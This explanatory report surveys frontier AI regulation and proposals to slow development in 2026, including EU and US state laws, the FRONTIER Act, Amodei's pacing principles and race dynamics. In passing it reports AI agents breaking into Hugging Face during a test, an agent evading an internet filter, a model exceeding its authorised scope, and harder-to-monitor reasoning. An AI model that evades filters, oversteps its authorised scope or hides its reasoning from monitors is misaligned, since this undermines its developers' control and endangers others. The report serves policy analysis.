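These triggers fail in different ways, so combining them makes sense, and European law does this. Using enough computation creates a presumption that a model is covered, which the developer can try to rebut. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its test results or its number of business users. In California, officials who find that a small model is dangerous can only recommend that the legislature change the definition.

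### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread widely, with a significant effect on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computation threshold. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

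These duties are broad, so a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other systemic risks, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and in most cases bring in outside evaluators. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

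The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk more narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

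- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test inside OpenAI. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

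New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million |
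| Harm covered | Serious, widespread effects on health, safety, rights or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
| Publication | Summary of training data | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
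| Outside check | Usually outside evaluators, under the Code | None required | None required |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Mondaq. The audits start in 2028, and the lawyer Jonathan Tam describes them as compliance audits. Such an audit checks whether a company did what it was supposed to do, without assessing whether that makes the model safe.

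A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of up to $600 million. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, about 26 minutes of that company's revenue. California's law therefore relies much more on embarrassment and on how journalists, investors and employees use the published documents.

### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that certain measures will follow if a model reaches a stated threshold. It lets people who disagree about when a danger will arrive agree on what to do if it does.

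OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, contains a threshold that one of the company's models has now reached. Under the April 2025 version, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Staff use automated tests to look for signs of this ability, and experts may then investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the process.

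OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the lower "High" level. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet tighter controls. It classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cybersecurity abilities.

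The release was consistent with the 2025 framework, which doesn't forbid releasing a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. The threshold also seems to have affected what the company did, because OpenAI stopped some work before it had proof of the danger and held back part of a product it could have sold. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the safeguards and stood to profit from the release. The framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

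Anthropic had made a firmer promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. It dropped the promise in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may lose its place to a careless one, leaving the public in at least as much danger as before. But if every developer adopts the same condition, nobody will pause in a close race, when the temptation to cut testing short is greatest. California's law allows a developer to make such a change to its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

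### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

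Companies can adopt voluntary agreements in weeks and drop a useless test without waiting for a legislature. The Accord also gives journalists and investors a public promise to ask about. But a company under financial pressure can abandon the Accord, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge, and a developer that never signed is not bound by it.

Both voluntary and compulsory schemes also need tests that different companies run in the same way. OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Without an agreed method, an auditor can confirm that a company ran a test but not that the test was sound.

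Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could help fill this gap if it had enough money and access to develop its own tests instead of endorsing those that companies already used. It would also need to be independent, because developers have an interest in standards that their models already meet.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It grew out of their 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which they later split into separate bills, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, recounts. The July version sorts developers into three tiers, with the duties of each added to those of the tier below:

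| Developer | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo an annual audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
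| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Retain a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

The bill defines catastrophic risk similarly to California, but its penalties are much larger. A developer that breaks the ordinary duties could pay up to $1 million a day for each continuing violation, or up to $365 million over a year. The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict or suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew a final order. The fine for defying an order could reach $10 million a day.

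The most heated argument has been over whether federal law should replace state law. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, including catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the earlier draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because of its sweeping limits on state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July bill for its own limits on state law and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

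Trahan changed course after the November elections. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill that would set a national minimum and let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill would also require more incident reporting, along with disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

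On the same day, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) outlined a second bipartisan proposal, the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties, and give the government emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could again go further. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

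Neither proposal had become law by early December. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress while Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts support from both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

### Finding dangers that nobody foresaw

California's law and the July version of the FRONTIER Act both define catastrophic risk to include only foreseeable risks. This is reasonable, since it would be unfair to punish a company for failing to assess a danger nobody could have imagined. But the duty to assess risks therefore leaves out the unforeseeable harms that make AGI hard to regulate.

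Capability thresholds have the same limitation. Testing a model against a cybersecurity threshold can usefully show that it is better at hacking than its developer expected, but it can't reveal dangers unrelated to hacking. A compliance audit checks whether a company has kept its promises, so if the company's framework never mentions agents that recruit one another through a message board, the auditor has no promise about them to check.

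The "single incident" requirement also excludes harm that builds up slowly or in many places. If a model's bad advice cost 20,000 households $50,000 each in separate transactions, the total loss of $1 billion would probably not count. The European definition is better suited to such cases because it doesn't require one large event.

Incident reporting is more promising, because officials can learn from incidents that nobody predicted. For example, in the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach, and all 92 people on board died. The American government then set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, which NASA still runs.

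Developers can learn much more by sharing the failures they find, even when each notices few. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of noticing a new kind of failure in a given year. If all five share what they find, each developer's chance of learning about the failure that year rises from 20% to 67%.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow to cover many near misses. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so the attack would not have counted. OpenAI might have had to report it under a separate clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but investigators found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The July FRONTIER Act is clearly better on this point, because its summary lists loss of control without requiring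 an injury. California will also publish only combined, anonymised information once a year, so other developers may wait months for a warning and then get too little detail to act on it.

Giving outsiders broad access is another way to find surprises. The European Commission can evaluate models itself, and the Code at least requires a search for risks beyond the four it lists. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers could see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time. But OpenAI missed the significance of the agents' message board even though its staff had seen an early sign of it, so access helps only if the people who have it can investigate what looks odd and get a decision from somebody senior.

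Whistleblower protection costs little and doesn't require a list of dangers, because an engineer can be worried by something she sees without knowing which legal category it belongs to. She needs to know whom to tell and that she will keep her job if she does.

### Cost, paperwork and self-reporting

Technology companies argue that different rules in each state will slow AI adoption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that replacing state AI laws with federal law would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the estimate rests on the association's assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption.

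That figure covers state AI laws in general, many of which affect ordinary businesses, so it is weak evidence about rules for a handful of frontier developers. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford staff to write a safety framework. It can also use much the same report to meet New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one. The complaint would be stronger if dozens of states demanded different tests of the same model, because each test would take up the time of the few people who can run it well.

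A more serious worry is that holding developers to their own commitments encourages them to write vague ones. A developer that promises to stop training whenever a particular test gives a bad result can break the law by carrying on, but a violation is hard to prove if it promised only to "take appropriate steps". Companies with the most precise commitments therefore run the greatest legal risk, and their lawyers will advise them to write something looser. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having officials set minimum requirements for every framework.

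A weakness of self-reporting is that the company decides what to look for and how to describe it. METR needed internal data to find that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the company's acceleration. Outside verification is the natural remedy. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for outside verification, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than a legislature could rewrite a law, and that the government could revoke the licences of verifiers whose work failed in practice.

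Verifiers may compete to please the companies that hire them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit-rating agencies gave their highest ratings to many bad mortgage investments whose sellers were paying for the ratings. The July FRONTIER Act would require licences for verifiers and an annual report to Congress on their independence, which should help. But revoking a licence after a failure works best when failures are small and frequent, and it comes too late if a verifier's first visible mistake is a catastrophe.

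The standard verifiers would apply makes this worse. Under the July bill, they would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. That requires estimating the odds of catastrophe, and well-informed people's estimates differ more than a hundredfold. Two honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer would choose which to hire. A more workable standard would be based on things a verifier can observe, such as whether the developer can stop all its agents within a minute and whether its monitors catch staff who pretend to be a misbehaving model.

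## Proposals to slow, cap or ban further development

The American state laws passed so far do not stop developers from building more capable models as fast as they like. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies, the governor of California and two members of Congress proposed limits on development. None had become law by early December. The table lists the main ideas from least to most strict.

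| Proposal | What triggers it | What it stops | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary delay | The developer's own concerns | Whatever the developer chooses | The developer |
| Waiting period | Completion of a much more capable model | Use of that model to improve later ones, for 60 to 90 days at first | The law sets the period; an agency can extend it |
| Cap on automated research | A finding that the risk has become unacceptable | AI research by AI systems beyond a set share of a company's computing power | The state of California |
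| Power to block training | A model reaches a capability threshold without matching safeguards | Training or use of the model | A qualified government agency |
| Ban on superintelligence | Passage of the law | AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and, for a time, advanced development in general | Congress |

### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started much of this debate in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models cheat, deceive and attack computer systems, so researchers can study how this happens and try to prevent it. Amodei believes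 that an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but no worse behaved could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast.

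Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is legally difficult because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Altman replied that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Some of the pressure also came from AI company employees, whose open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", Amodei links to in his essay.

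On 30 November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law for frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

1. Developers assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They also report serious incidents.
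2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators, under a system similar to bank supervision.
4. Developers wait before they use a much more capable model to build its successors.
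5. Regulators can block models that pass certain capability thresholds if safety has not improved to match.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one and would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In an earlier essay, he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, focused on milder measures such as transparency laws because most policymakers would accept little else.

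### What companies have done voluntarily

OpenAI has paused parts of its work several times. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

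OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has also stopped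 general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Nobody outside the companies can yet say whether these delays made the models safer. The most concrete result is that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI, but the count doesn't show how many of them mattered. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Rivals did not stop during this period, and Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

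Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it. He describes his company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end them at any time. In February it dropped its promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, but nine months later it delayed a model, so a company's written policy is evidently a poor guide to what it will do.

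### A wait before a new model helps build the next

The 60 to 90 day waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next with no human involved. During the wait, a developer could use its new model for safety work but not to make later models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction from getting out of control.

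The developer could continue its research with older models during the wait. Suppose developing the next model would take 180 days with the old model's help. The table shows how long development would take if the new model, once the developer was allowed to use it, made the remaining work go 2 or 10 times as fast.

| Length of the wait | Development time if the new model doubles the speed | Development time if it makes work 10 times as fast |
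|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

The rule slows development only a little while AI gives researchers modest help. It slows development much more once AI does most of the research, which is when people would most need time to study a new model before relying on it. This is attractive because nobody has to predict when research will accelerate.

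But even with the longest wait in the table, the next model arrives well before the 180 days are up. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, objected that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The rule also depends on what counts as a much more capable model. A developer might make ten small improvements in a row, none large enough to trigger it.

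Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the rule on itself. The 14 days start when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and during that time it can still use the model for security and safety research if it has judged internal use safe. In the table, this adds only 7 days to development at double speed and 13 days at ten times the speed. The rule may not face a serious test until Anthropic finishes its next model, which it will not start training before January.

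### A cap on automated research

California's proposal would let the state limit how much AI research AI systems can do, rather than when they can start. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, ordered state agencies in September to recommend stronger rules. He presented their 85-page report in Washington on 18 November 2026 and called it a template for federal law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The report, which the governor's office summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends state safety standards, independent testing at every stage of development, emergency shutdown powers, and authority to cap recursive self-improvement.

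Under the cap Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could limit that share if it judged that the risk had become unacceptable.

Capping the share of computing power that a company uses for automated research would not necessarily limit how much of that research it does. If California set the cap at 20% and a company then doubled its total computing power, the company could do twice as much automated research and still comply. Better models would also allow more research with the same computing power. The state would have to lower the percentage regularly or set a fixed amount instead.

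Wiblin warns that companies could evade a badly drafted cap by relabelling their work. An agent that fixes a fault in a customer's billing software is clearly not doing AI research, but it is less clear whether fixing a similar fault in the software that schedules training runs would count.

The cap's political prospects are uncertain. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. But Wiblin points out that when Becerra welcomed the report, he named several of its recommendations and left out the cap. Companies could also sue, perhaps arguing that the law violates free speech or regulates business outside the state.

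A California law could also come too late. By default, one passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, after self-improvement has begun in earnest if it starts next summer, as Wiblin fears. A two-thirds vote in both houses would let the law take effect immediately. Democrats hold enough seats for this, but they would have few votes to spare on the strongest rules. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

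### Power to block training without proof of safeguards

The cap would slow research without requiring anyone to assess a particular model. Amodei's fifth principle would let an agency block the training or use of a model whose abilities had outgrown its developer's safety measures. He prefers this to a limit on computing power, and suggests that a body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency that tests AI, could set the thresholds. As Portfolio notes, the agency could act without identifying an imminent danger. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, let the government suspend only models that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

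This would regulate AI more like medicines, which a company can't sell until it has shown that they are safe and effective. But Amodei gives no thresholds, so the principle could be nearly as strict as a pause if no safeguard ever satisfied the agency, or it could change very little.

Altman and Brockman made a related proposal on the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can surpass people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was vastly beyond their understanding. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. News' *OpenAI proposes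 limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a way of expressing a model's average prediction error, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers can forecast this error before training, so a regulator could know in advance when a threshold was near, but not which abilities the model would have. Later training can also add abilities without reducing perplexity. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, published his company's perplexity results on the same day as OpenAI, but said the measure was not enough alone, according to Portfolio.

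To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could monitor its model reliably. OpenAI might find this hard. It has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and Brockman expects advanced models to do more of their computation without writing it out. The statement does not specify where the thresholds would lie or who would judge whether a developer had met the conditions.

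### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Sanders argued that a driver heading for a cliff should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

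The pause would give companies a strong reason to support regulation, because they couldn't resume work without it. At present they lose nothing if Congress does not act.

The permanent ban would be harder to apply. A pocket calculator surpasses everyone at arithmetic, so a workable law would have to specify how many abilities count. It would also have to specify how to test them and what a developer should do if it learns only after training that its system is illegal. Congress could avoid these questions by banning training runs above a certain size. That rule would be easier to check, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, as existing computing thresholds do.

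President Trump could veto either version. He has called appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy", as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports.

### Rivals that carry on

The most common objection to all these proposals is that a country or company that slows down will be overtaken by one that doesn't. *The Suicide Region* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to AGI, explains why the fear of catastrophe may not be enough to stop a race.

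A simplified version has two countries. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The winner gains 50 and the loser loses 50. If either country races, there is also a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each of them 1,000, which is an average loss of 100. The table gives the average result for one of them:

| | The other country waits | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **It waits** | 0 | −150 |
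| **It races** | −50 | −100 |

A country that expects the other to wait should wait too, since 0 is better than −50. If it expects the other to race, it should race, since −100 is better than −150. The disaster lowers both figures in the last column by 100, so it doesn't affect that choice, and wouldn't even if it were ten times as bad. Both countries can therefore race knowing the danger, although both would be better off if neither did.

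The paper also argues that smaller disasters would not deter those racing to build AGI, because winning would be worth just as much afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefly slowed some of their work in 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, which is a partial counterexample.

The result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. In the example, if joining the race raised the chance of disaster by more than five percentage points, a country would do better to wait even if its rival raced. Joining could easily add that much risk, because two hurried developers have twice as many chances to make a fatal mistake and each leaves the other less time for testing.

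Amodei wants the United States to build a large enough lead over China to allow time for safety work. He would restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and protect model weights from theft. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of such a lead, so the United States could delay only a few times before losing it, unless China slowed down too. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger and doubts that China would go on to advance the state of the art very far. If Chinese developers make progress partly by copying American models, they will have less to copy when American companies slow down.

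Suleyman goes further and says a deal with China is the only workable option, because an uncontrolled system is as dangerous to its makers as to their rivals. Competition inside the United States may be no easier to restrain. Scientific American quoted one response to an earlier Anthropic proposal: "I’m not even talking China—Elon Musk would never slow down." Musk later endorsed Amodei's September essay, though the endorsement did not require him to do anything.

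### Rules that favour the largest companies

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself at the expense of competitors, over a draft bill its lobbyists circulated in Congress. Portfolio reports that, according to Sacks, the bill's duties would begin at a hundredth of the computing power needed to train today's leading models, and the total would include both a model's original training and any later training.

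Suppose a leading model takes 10²⁷ operations to train, which would put the threshold at 10²⁵. A start-up downloads a free model that took 10²⁵ operations and uses another 10²³ to adapt it for dentists. If Sacks is right about the draft, the start-up might need audits and embedded evaluators, although its own work used only 1% of the threshold. A large company could easily absorb that cost, but a firm with dozens of small, specialised models could not.

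This is a good objection to a badly chosen threshold, but the threshold is easy to fix. A law could count only the computation that a company used itself, or could cover only companies that also spend above a minimum amount, as the FRONTIER Act does. Amodei says his rules should apply only, or at least mainly, to companies at the frontier. A 60-day wait before a frontier model is used to help build its successor would not affect the dental start-up.

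People who want stricter rules have also criticized Anthropic's lobbying. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's second essay. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. He suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports that bill.

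Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, is more worried about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes pages about keeping AI aligned but nothing about the officials who would have the power to stop it. A right of appeal to a court and a time limit on each order, like the one in the July FRONTIER Act, would partly address his concern.

### Who should set the pace

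Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not be the one to decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that the September plan would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise it whenever it became inconvenient. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

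Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluator. Bank supervisors have influence because the law places them inside banks and backs them with large fines. An evaluator whom a company has invited in has neither advantage. She may sit beside people who earn five times her salary for similar work, so she is likely to apply for a job there eventually. Karpf compares this to the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its misleading accounts.

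His article appeared ten weeks before Amodei's second essay, in which Amodei accepts much of this. Amodei now writes that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation. Compulsory compliance doesn't remove the problem of the evaluator's next job. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's report offers a more practical answer, suggesting that state officials could assign evaluators to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own, and could revoke the licences of evaluators who were not independent enough.

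Mowshowitz writes that, under the voluntary scheme, companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Whether the proposals are strong enough

Casar replied to Amodei's second essay that "Blog posts are nice" but "Laws are better", and that the law should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but doubts that Amodei's first three principles could be enforced against a company that wanted to evade them. The major companies already test their models and publish risk reports, but a reluctant company could write a report that met every legal requirement and revealed nothing useful. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it takes more seriously.

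Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a more basic objection. They argue that scientists can't reliably tell what dangers a model will pose, so a regulator that approves models one at a time will sometimes approve a dangerous one, and the developer will then be able to advertise the approval. Given how often tests have misjudged what models can do, this is a strong argument against relying on approval alone. It is a weaker argument for banning superintelligence, because enforcing a ban would also require testing models. A halt to all large training runs would avoid this problem, but its drawbacks would be much greater.

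Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. Amodei's answer would be useful because such a pause would remove the concern about authoritarian states. If he still said no, the main disagreement would be about whether anyone can build AI safely, and Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei thinks this is possible.

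### The benefits that a delay would postpone

Amodei also argues against delay from personal experience. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to many deaths, and whether it prevented more would depend on how great the danger is and what people learned in the meantime.

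The proposals differ widely in how much they would postpone. A waiting period restricts what a developer does with a new model inside its own laboratory. A hospital or drug company could use that model from the first day but would have to wait longer for the next one. A cap on automated research works similarly. A delay like Anthropic's postpones one company's next product by weeks, and customers can buy from a competitor in the meantime.

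The Sanders and Casar bill would have greater drawbacks. Its temporary pause would hold back every advanced model until Congress agreed on regulations, which could take years. Its permanent ban would also give up any cure that only a superintelligent system could find. Supporters can reply that nobody knows whether such cures exist, and that researchers have barely begun to use existing models. That reply is reasonable for most diseases, but it is little comfort to someone dying of a disease that existing models can't help with.

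### International agreements

An agreement among governments would address the objection about rivals, if each could trust the others to keep it. The most ambitious plan came in May 2025 from an expert panel reporting to the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, a group of former assembly presidents. The panel recommended that the assembly hold a special session on AGI to consider a global early-warning observatory, an international system for certifying AGI as safe, a framework convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency.

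These institutions would take time to build. The international atomic agency that President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 did not open until 1957, whereas Amodei's worst fears concern the next 6 to 12 months.

The United States and China have taken a more modest first step. After a summit in September, the White House announced further talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the reporting channel. It could help the two governments avoid mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

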